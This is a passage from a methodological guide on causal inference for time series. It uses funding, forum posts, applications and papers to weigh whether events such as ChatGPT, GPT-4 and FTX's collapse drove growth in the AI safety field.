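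All of these would have increased posts about AI and left other topics alone, so the comparison can't separate them. A sudden jump fits the first essay or the new models better than it fits recruitment, which should work gradually, but recruits may have helped keep the number of posts high afterward. The data show a rise specific to AI, which is compatible with both the ideas explanation and the capability explanation of the field's growth.

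The LessWrong post charts the data but doesn't run a regression. To run one, an analyst could use the 24 months from December 2020 to November 2022, with 16 months before the jump and 8 from April on. Extending the series past November 2022 would bring in the response to ChatGPT and, from January 2023, the effect of the site giving more prominence to posts on rationality. The analyst would also have to allow for people having singled out April after seeing the jump.

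### Choosing and using a comparison series

A good comparison series is affected by the rival cause but not by the event. Similarity to the main series isn't enough, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018) show in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies of public health*, with data from the English Midlands. After local authorities there reduced street lighting, road casualties at night fell, though people had feared a rise. Daytime casualties on the same roads also fell, which dimmer lights can't explain, so some other local change, perhaps in road layout or police records, was a more likely cause. Using night-time casualties in a closely matched region as the comparison didn't remove the false effect, because that region had not gone through the same local change.

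LessWrong posts on other topics share the site's software, moderators and visitors with AI posts, so they are a good comparison for testing whether the site itself caused the rise. AI posts on the EA Forum would help test whether AI news caused it, because the two forums share that news but not LessWrong's site changes. If AI posts jumped only on LessWrong, new AI models would be a less likely cause, but a jump on both forums would be harder to interpret because some EA Forum users also read Yudkowsky's essays.

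The simplest way to use a comparison series is to subtract it from the main series in each month and run the regression on the difference. If posts on other topics in the invented forum also jumped by 6 in month 7, the estimated effect would fall from 15 to 9. When posts on every topic rise by the same percentage, dividing the main series by the comparison series works better than subtracting, because larger topics gain more posts.

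Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, compared several methods by simulation and found that analyzing the difference between the two series was among the most reliable. Adding the comparison series to the regression as an explanatory variable left an error of about half the true effect, even in the easiest scenario. They also found that differences between the two series' earlier trends are easy to miss. In noisy series with 24 observations, a test detected them only about a quarter of the time.

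Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend reporting the results with and without the comparison series. If both results show an effect, the event is a more likely cause. If the effect disappears with the comparison, something else probably moved both series. If the effect appears only with the comparison, the comparison series may have changed instead.

### How the estimate can go wrong

When another event happens at the same time, the regression measures the combined effect. A comparison series can help detect a general event, such as a site redesign, because other topics should respond too. An event that concerns only AI does not appear in the comparison series, so the analyst has to check a list of releases, gifts and policy changes from the same months.

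A later event can also distort the result. In simulations by van Leeuwen and colleagues, leaving out a second shock made the first level shift look too large. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if a model includes only ChatGPT, its estimate of ChatGPT's effect may include part of GPT-4's. A model with terms for both events needs at least two observations between them to estimate a separate slope for that period, which yearly data can't provide.

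A measurement break usually appears as a sudden jump or drop in the exact month a counting rule changed, and it often affects unrelated series from the same source. In a study of suicides in Spain during the financial crisis, Lopez Bernal and colleagues used accidental deaths as the comparison because both go through similar judicial review and recording. Safety preprints can likewise be compared with preprints on another topic under the same arXiv rules.

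Choosing the wrong lag can almost erase a real effect. The table shows what happens in the invented series when the analyst moves T by two months:

| First affected month assumed | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|
| Month 5 (too early) | 1 | +2.7 |
| Month 7 (correct) | 15 | +1.0 |
| Month 9 (too late) | 3 | −0.8 |

If T is too late, the high values for months 7 and 8 count as part of the earlier trend and make it too steep. If T is too early, the low values for months 5 and 6 lower the start of the later line, and the jump looks like faster growth. In both cases, several values fall below the fitted line and then several fall above it around the true date. The analyst can try other plausible lags as a check but should keep the original choice as the main result, because picking the best-fitting lag amounts to searching for a break date.

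Fitting a trend with the wrong shape can produce a false effect. For example, a series might start at 100 posts and grow exactly 5% a month for two years, with no event. If an analyst fits separate straight lines before and after an imaginary event at the midpoint, the estimated level shift is close to zero, but the monthly increase appears to rise from 6.4 posts to 11.6. The misfit is visible in the earlier observations, which curve around their line, lying above it at both ends and below it in the middle. Other placebo dates would also give a false slope change, but fitting the lines on a logarithmic scale would remove it.

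Adding a curve to the model is a risky fix when the series is short. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had only three tests from after the first lockdown for one group of more than 42,000 Dutch pupils. Learning seemed to slow by a quarter after the lockdown when the model assumed a straight earlier trend, but it seemed to speed up sharply when the model included a squared term. An effect that reverses after such a small change to the model is too uncertain to report as a finding.

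Finally, the event may affect the comparison series. LessWrong's staff worried that AI was crowding out other topics, so they arranged for an author to publish a rationality handbook as a series of posts over a month. Those posts raised the comparison series, which would make the rise in AI posts look slightly smaller than it was. The event could also lower the comparison series. One reader reported visiting the site less often because there was too much about AI to read. If people like that stop writing about other topics, the effect on AI posts will look too large. Plotting the two series separately shows which one moved, and the analyst can leave the handbook posts out of the count.

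## Comparing events that are few and close together

A comparison series can help rule out a site redesign as the cause of a jump, but not a second event that also concerns AI. One remedy is to study several events of the same kind together. If applications to training programs rise after each of ten model releases, coincidence is unlikely, because something else would have had to raise applications at the right moment ten times. Economists call this design an event study. They developed it on samples of dozens or hundreds of events, but AI safety has had only a handful, many within the same few months.

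### From stock prices to policy research

An early event study, by James Dolley in 1933, examined 95 stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. The price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes how the method developed from there. For each event, the analyst uses the preceding months to estimate the share's normal return (its usual percentage change in price) and subtracts this from the actual return. The analyst then numbers the days from the event, so that day 0 is the day it happened whatever the calendar date, and averages over all N events:

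average effect on day k = (1/N) × Σ (actual return on day k − normal return on day k)

MacKinlay applied this to 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. When earnings were better than analysts had forecast, the shares returned 0.97% more than normal on the day of the announcement. When earnings were worse, the shares returned 0.68% less than normal, and when earnings were close to the forecast, the difference from normal was small enough to be chance.

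Averaging works because unrelated news about each company tends to cancel out. If chance typically moves a share by 2% on a given day, it moves the average over N independent events by only 2% ÷ √N. With this noise, an event study has a 94% chance of detecting a true effect of 1% if it covers 50 events, but only 35% with ten events and 20% with five. Less frequent data can lower that chance just as much. With 50 events, it falls from 94% with daily data to 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data.

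Policy researchers use the same method for laws that states or countries adopt at different times. They align each state's data on the date it adopted the law and compare it with states that have not. The effect can differ from place to place. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, notes that late adopters may do better because they learned from early ones. Most AI safety series cover the whole field, so there is no equivalent of a state without the law.

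### Listing the events

The analyst should write down a rule for choosing events before looking at the series. The rule might include every public gift of at least $10 million for AI safety since 2015, or every model that set a record on a particular benchmark index. It also has to specify which of a gift's several dates counts. A list made from memory will favor events that people remember because growth followed them, while a rule also includes the gifts and releases that no growth followed.

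A long list creates a different problem. Between February 2022 and March 2023, the FTX Future Fund opened, Yudkowsky published his "Death With Dignity" essay, Google released PaLM, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, FTX collapsed, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. With nine events in 14 months, it is easy to find one to explain a jump in a series during that period or soon after.

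Even a much sparser list can explain almost anything if the analyst allows a wide range of lags. Suppose that events happen at random, twice a year on average, and that an effect may appear at any time up to 18 months later. The average number of events in the 18 months before any given date is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The probability that there was at least one is:

1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

So 95% of all dates follow some event closely enough for it to count as a possible cause. Finding one before a jump is therefore no evidence that it caused the jump. A shorter list and a narrower lag make such a match more informative:

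| Events on the list | Lag allowed | Dates that follow some event |
|---|---|---|
| Two a year | 0 to 18 months | 95% |
| One every two years | 0 to 18 months | 53% |
| Two a year | 6 to 9 months | 39% |
| One every two years | 6 to 9 months | 12% |

### Averaging three to ten events

The average of a few events may not resemble any of them. Suppose that monthly applications rose by 5 above their trend after each of four model releases and by 80 after a fifth. The average rise is 20, but no single release was followed by a rise close to that. The standard error is 15, so the average isn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.25), even though the fifth release may have had a large effect. MacKinlay warns that one or two cases can dominate a small study. Analysts should therefore plot every event separately, report the median (here 5) and repeat the calculation leaving out each event in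 turn.

Counting how often a series is above or below its trend after an event is less sensitive to one extreme case. If the events have no effect and the series is equally likely to be above or below its trend after each one, it will be above trend after three out of three events one time in eight, and after five out of five one time in 32. So being above trend after all three events is weak evidence of an effect.

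The months before each event need as much attention as the months after it. If applications were already rising faster than their trend three months before the typical release, the release can't fully explain the increase unless people expected it.

Averaging also assumes that the events are far enough apart. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if the analyst follows each event for six months, the same ten or eleven weeks of growth count toward both. The two results are not independent, and the usual formula overstates the precision of their average. Merging events whose windows overlap would avoid this, but with six-month windows, all nine events of 2022 and 2023 merge into one.

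### What placebo dates can show about a single event

When only one event is left, the analyst can compare it with dates on which it did not happen. This means calculating the change in the series at every possible date and ranking the real one among them:

p = rank of the real date ÷ number of dates

The p-value is smallest when the event's change ranks first, as the largest of all. Five years of monthly data have 60 dates, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/60, or about 0.017. For twelve years of yearly data, it is 1/12, or about 0.083. Reaching the usual 5% level by this method takes at least 20 dates, so the yearly series can't reach it even if the field grew tenfold in the year of the event.

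An analyst who compares the six months before each date with the six months after it can use only 49 of the 60 months in the series, because the others have too little data on one side.

The p-value is valid only if the event was equally likely to happen on any of the placebo dates. Donors often give when a field is already expanding, and comparing those gifts with placebo dates from quiet years makes ordinary growth look exceptional. If the analyst picked an event because the series jumped, it will rank near the top even if it had no effect. If other real events fall on the placebo dates, their jumps make the tested event look less unusual than it is.

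Placebo groups can supplement placebo dates. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) covers studies in which an event affected a single unit, such as a state. The analyst combines unaffected units into a weighted average that matched the affected unit before the event, then measures how far the two diverge afterward. The analyst then repeats the comparison, treating each unaffected unit in turn as the affected one, to see how often a gap at least as large appears by chance. AI safety could be the affected unit among ten research fields, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/10.

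### Two events in the same month

FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The bankruptcy suddenly reduced funding for AI safety, and the release showed how far AI capabilities had advanced. If an analyst could measure their effects separately, the two events could help distinguish growth in the field caused by funding from growth caused by advances in capabilities.

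The model for a single event has one indicator, which is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. With two events it becomes:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·F(t) + g·G(t)

Here F(t) is the indicator for FTX and G(t) is the indicator for ChatGPT. In a monthly series, both are 0 up to October 2022 and 1 from November. Because they are identical, the last two terms reduce to (c + g)·F(t), and the regression can estimate the sum c + g but not c and g separately. If the sum is 12, c and g could be 12 and 0, 0 and 12, or −20 and 32, and all three pairs would fit the data equally well. More years of data don't help, because the indicators stay identical.

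Because ChatGPT came out on the last day of November, an analyst could start its indicator in December. The two indicators would then differ only in November, and the estimate for FTX would depend entirely on that month's figure. If FTX's collapse reduced hiring only from January, the regression would wrongly attribute the drop to ChatGPT. Daily data provide 19 days between the events, which is enough time to see a change in forum posts but not in hiring or papers.

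Researchers had the same problem with COVID-19 restrictions. *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave* cites a finding that almost 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the same measures within two weeks. *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and population mobility* explains that a regression can separate the effects of measures that overlap only partly, but the estimates become very imprecise. The study therefore also used the strictness of each measure, which differed between countries and over time.

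### Effective altruism before and after FTX

Most of the published data on FTX's effect concern effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* (2023), by an anonymous EA Forum user, compared public figures from before the bankruptcy with those from the following ten months or so:

| Series | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
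| Subscribers to the EA newsletter | 289 more each month | 153 fewer each month |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds, which runs the LTFF | Always more than a year earlier | 10% to 20% fewer than a year earlier |
| Rise in those donors from November to December | 36% (average of five years) | 6% (2022) |
| Logged-in EA Forum users | Up 143% in a year (October 2022) | Unchanged in a year (August 2023) |

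New pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to commit part of their income to charity, also fell about 70% from 2022 to 2023. The author concludes that FTX was the main cause, because so many series turned at the same time. Cryptocurrency prices and inflation can't explain that timing, since Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value by October 2022 and American inflation had been high since 2021.

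Staff at the organizations replied with other explanations. 80,000 Hours had spent very little on marketing in late 2022, and its figures recovered by the third quarter of 2023. The second half of 2022 had also been unusually good, partly because of the publicity for MacAskill's book, so some decline was likely anyway. Part of the newsletter's decline came from an error in CEA's data. The corrected count for September 2023 was 606 higher, which reduces the average loss from 153 subscribers a month to about 86.

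ChatGPT is not a plausible cause of these declines, because a new chatbot gives people little reason to stop donating or to cancel a newsletter. Pledges also fell before ChatGPT came out. The head of Giving What We Can reported that daily numbers of new pledgers and donors dropped sharply in mid-November, about two weeks earlier. However, the organization's board had also told it to pause its year-end campaigns around then, as part of the legal response to the crisis. The drop therefore reflects both damage to the movement's reputation and a loss of advertising. FTX's collapse caused both, but only the reputational damage shows that people had turned away.

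ChatGPT could have hidden part of the damage from FTX. One reader of the analysis pointed out that if forecasters in September 2022 had known how much public interest in AI risk was about to grow, they would have predicted faster growth for effective altruism. A flat series may therefore combine a large loss from FTX with a large gain from AI news. Data up to August 2023 suggested that Google searches related to existential risk from AI would grow 269% that year, while searches for effective altruism would fall 21%.

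CEA reports that engagement with its programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew 20% to 25% in 2025. An analysis that ended in 2023 could not have distinguished a lasting decline from a two-year slump.

### Which series can separate FTX from ChatGPT

The two events should have affected AI safety in different ways:

| Series | Expected effect of FTX | Expected effect of ChatGPT | Can an analyst separate them? |
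|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Immediate fall | Later rise | The fall, but not the recovery |
| Grant applications | Rise | Rise | Not from the total |
| Forum use | Burst of posts about the community, then a decline | More posts about AI | Partly, by day and topic |
| Papers | Gradual loss | Gradual gain | Only the combined effect |

Funding has the best documentation. In a statement updated on November 13, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it can't have caused that decision. The funder gave three reasons for becoming more selective: FTX, a fall in the price of Meta shares that had reduced its available money, and the growing number of projects that needed support. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* found little correlation between the funder's spending and estimates of Dustin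 Moskovitz's wealth, which makes the share price a less convincing cause.

The pause can make delayed grants look like a response to ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month and to fund them within three months. If it would normally have awarded $6 million a month, but $4 million moved from December to February, awards would rise from $2 million in December to $10 million in February, and ChatGPT would appear to have caused a fivefold increase. Adding up the awards from November to March removes most of this distortion.

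The pause ended around the turn of the year, according to Karnofsky's (2023) announcement for Open Philanthropy, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. He estimated that only about 55% of the money it had granted for such work in the previous 18 months would meet its new standard. He still expected its total funding to stay flat or rise, because FTX's collapse had left so many good projects without a funder. A rise in Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 could therefore also be an effect of that collapse. An analyst should add up the two funders' grants to see whether the field had more money or only a different donor.

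Grant applications are less useful because both events should have raised them. Open Philanthropy invited former FTX grantees to apply, while ChatGPT may have drawn in newcomers. Counting the two groups separately would help. MATS's detailed application counts start too late to be useful, with a round that opened in April 2023, after both events and the release of GPT-4.

Forum data come closest to separating the events by date alone. The EA Forum had 19 days of discussion about FTX before ChatGPT was released, and an analyst can count posts about AI separately from posts about the community. But AI safety became the forum's most common topic only in March 2023, when GPT-4 and the open letter appeared, so an analyst can't attribute that change to ChatGPT alone.

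Paper counts respond too slowly to separate the events. A grant that FTX failed to pay in November 2022 would mostly have reduced the number of papers between 2023 and 2025, when researchers were also publishing work prompted by ChatGPT. In 2024, the share of safety papers at the main conferences was twice the level expected from its earlier trend. Other influences more than offset any loss from FTX's collapse in this series, but the figures don't show how large that loss was.

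### Opposite predictions and unequal exposure

Two explanations may predict the same change in one data series but different changes in another. In 1965 the legal scholar Henry Manne proposed using share prices to test two explanations for company takeovers. If mergers were profitable because they reduced competition, both companies' share prices should rise. If the buyer was paying for control of the target, only the target's price should rise. According to MacKinlay, later event studies found average gains of more than 20% for the targets' shareholders and almost none for the buyers', which supports Manne's second explanation.

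A similar test for AI safety could compare organizations that depended on FTX with others that did not. Suppose staff grew 5% in 2023 at groups that had received most of their money from the Future Fund, and 30% at similar groups with other donors. ChatGPT was equally available to both, so its effect should largely cancel out, and the difference of 25 percentage points would be the estimated effect of FTX's collapse. This estimate would probably be too low, because Open Philanthropy became more selective toward everyone after the collapse, which slowed the second group's growth too. If that group would otherwise have grown 40%, the collapse reduced the first group's growth by 35 points.

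Using the share of each group's budget that came from FTX would make the comparison more precise, as using the strictness of each measure did in the COVID-19 study. If groups that got 80% of their money from FTX shrank more than groups that got 40%, and those shrank more than groups that got none, a general change in the field would be a less likely explanation for the decline.

Exposure also differed between groups of people. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that satisfaction among effective altruists fell by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale. Outside the movement, only 13 of 233 university students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or its founder in interviews. Machine learning researchers without ties to the movement or its funders are therefore a good group for studying the effect of ChatGPT, since the loss of FTX's money should hardly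 have affected them. Papers without links to safety organizations account for about 85% of the growth in safety papers since 2019, which is hard to explain by one donor's collapse.

Comparing countries is less promising. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, for example, but Chinese researchers could read about it and study similar models.

### When the response comes before the event

People often act on what they expect, so a response can begin before the event. In MacKinlay's data, shares of companies with good news had already gained 1.0% more than normal over the 20 days before the announcement. By the end of the announcement day the gain had reached 2.0%, so about half of it came before the announcement.

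A before-and-after comparison can miss an event's effect if people respond before the event. Suppose a program receives 100 applications a month, and a donor tells its staff that a large gift will arrive in June. The staff advertise new places in March, and applications rise to 120 a month from then on. Comparing March through May with June through August would show no change, even though the gift raised applications by 20%.

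People can also delay applying until after an event, which makes its effect look too large. Suppose 100 people normally apply each month, but 20 a month put off applying in April and May because they expect better terms in June. Applications might then be 80 a month in April and May and 120 a month in June and July before returning to 100. Comparing the two months before the change with the two months after gives an increase of 50%, even though everyone who applied would have done so anyway.

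An analyst can account for people responding before an event by dating it from the first public or private news of it and leaving out the months between that news and the event. FTX's collapse is unusually useful because hardly anyone planned for it. Gifts are harder to handle this way because donors usually talk to recipients for months before announcing anything.

Anticipation also complicates one of the main arguments against the capability explanation. AI safety's share of EA Forum posts began to rise around autumn 2021, and technical organizations began to multiply the same year. Both happened before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused either. But earlier AI progress could have, because people who followed AI closely had seen earlier models and may have expected something like ChatGPT. To support that explanation, someone would have to find people who said in 2021 that recent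 models had changed their plans.

### Reasons given at the time and afterward

Dated documents can supply that kind of evidence. People often give their reasons for acting in grant applications, board minutes, job advertisements and funding announcements, and the dates limit what they could have known at the time. Open Philanthropy announced its pause before ChatGPT came out, so the announcement is strong evidence about what caused the pause.

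Explanations that people give later are less reliable because people misremember dates and may prefer a reason that makes them look good. A charity that lost donors after a scandal has a motive to blame the stock market, and a group raising money for AI safety has a motive to emphasize AI progress. Even a prompt answer may not predict behavior. In December 2022, 38% of surveyed effective altruists said the FTX crisis had made them less likely to associate with the movement, but they did not necessarily withdraw from it.

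Organizations may also keep their reasons private. The board ordered Giving What We Can to pause its campaigns, but this seems to have become widely known only 11 months later, when the organization's head mentioned it in a forum comment. An analyst relying on public statements from 2022 would have missed the order.

Testimony is also biased toward events that caused growth. People who founded an organization because of ChatGPT can say so in an interview, but interviewers are unlikely to find people who gave up on founding one because FTX's money disappeared, since they have no organization. Lists of rejected, withdrawn and unpaid FTX grants would help locate these people.

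Analysts can limit their bias by deciding in advance which statements count as naming money, ideas or AI progress as a reason. Two people can then classify the documents separately, without seeing the dates. Counting the reasons by month shows whether AI progress became a more common reason before ChatGPT's release or only afterward.

Successive versions of the same plan are better still, because they record what an organization intended before and after each event. Suppose a group planned ten hires for 2023 in its October budget, cut this to four on November 20 and raised it to eight in January. The cut can't be a response to ChatGPT, which had not come out yet. The increase could be a response to ChatGPT or the result of a new grant, so the analyst would still need to read the January budget for the reason.
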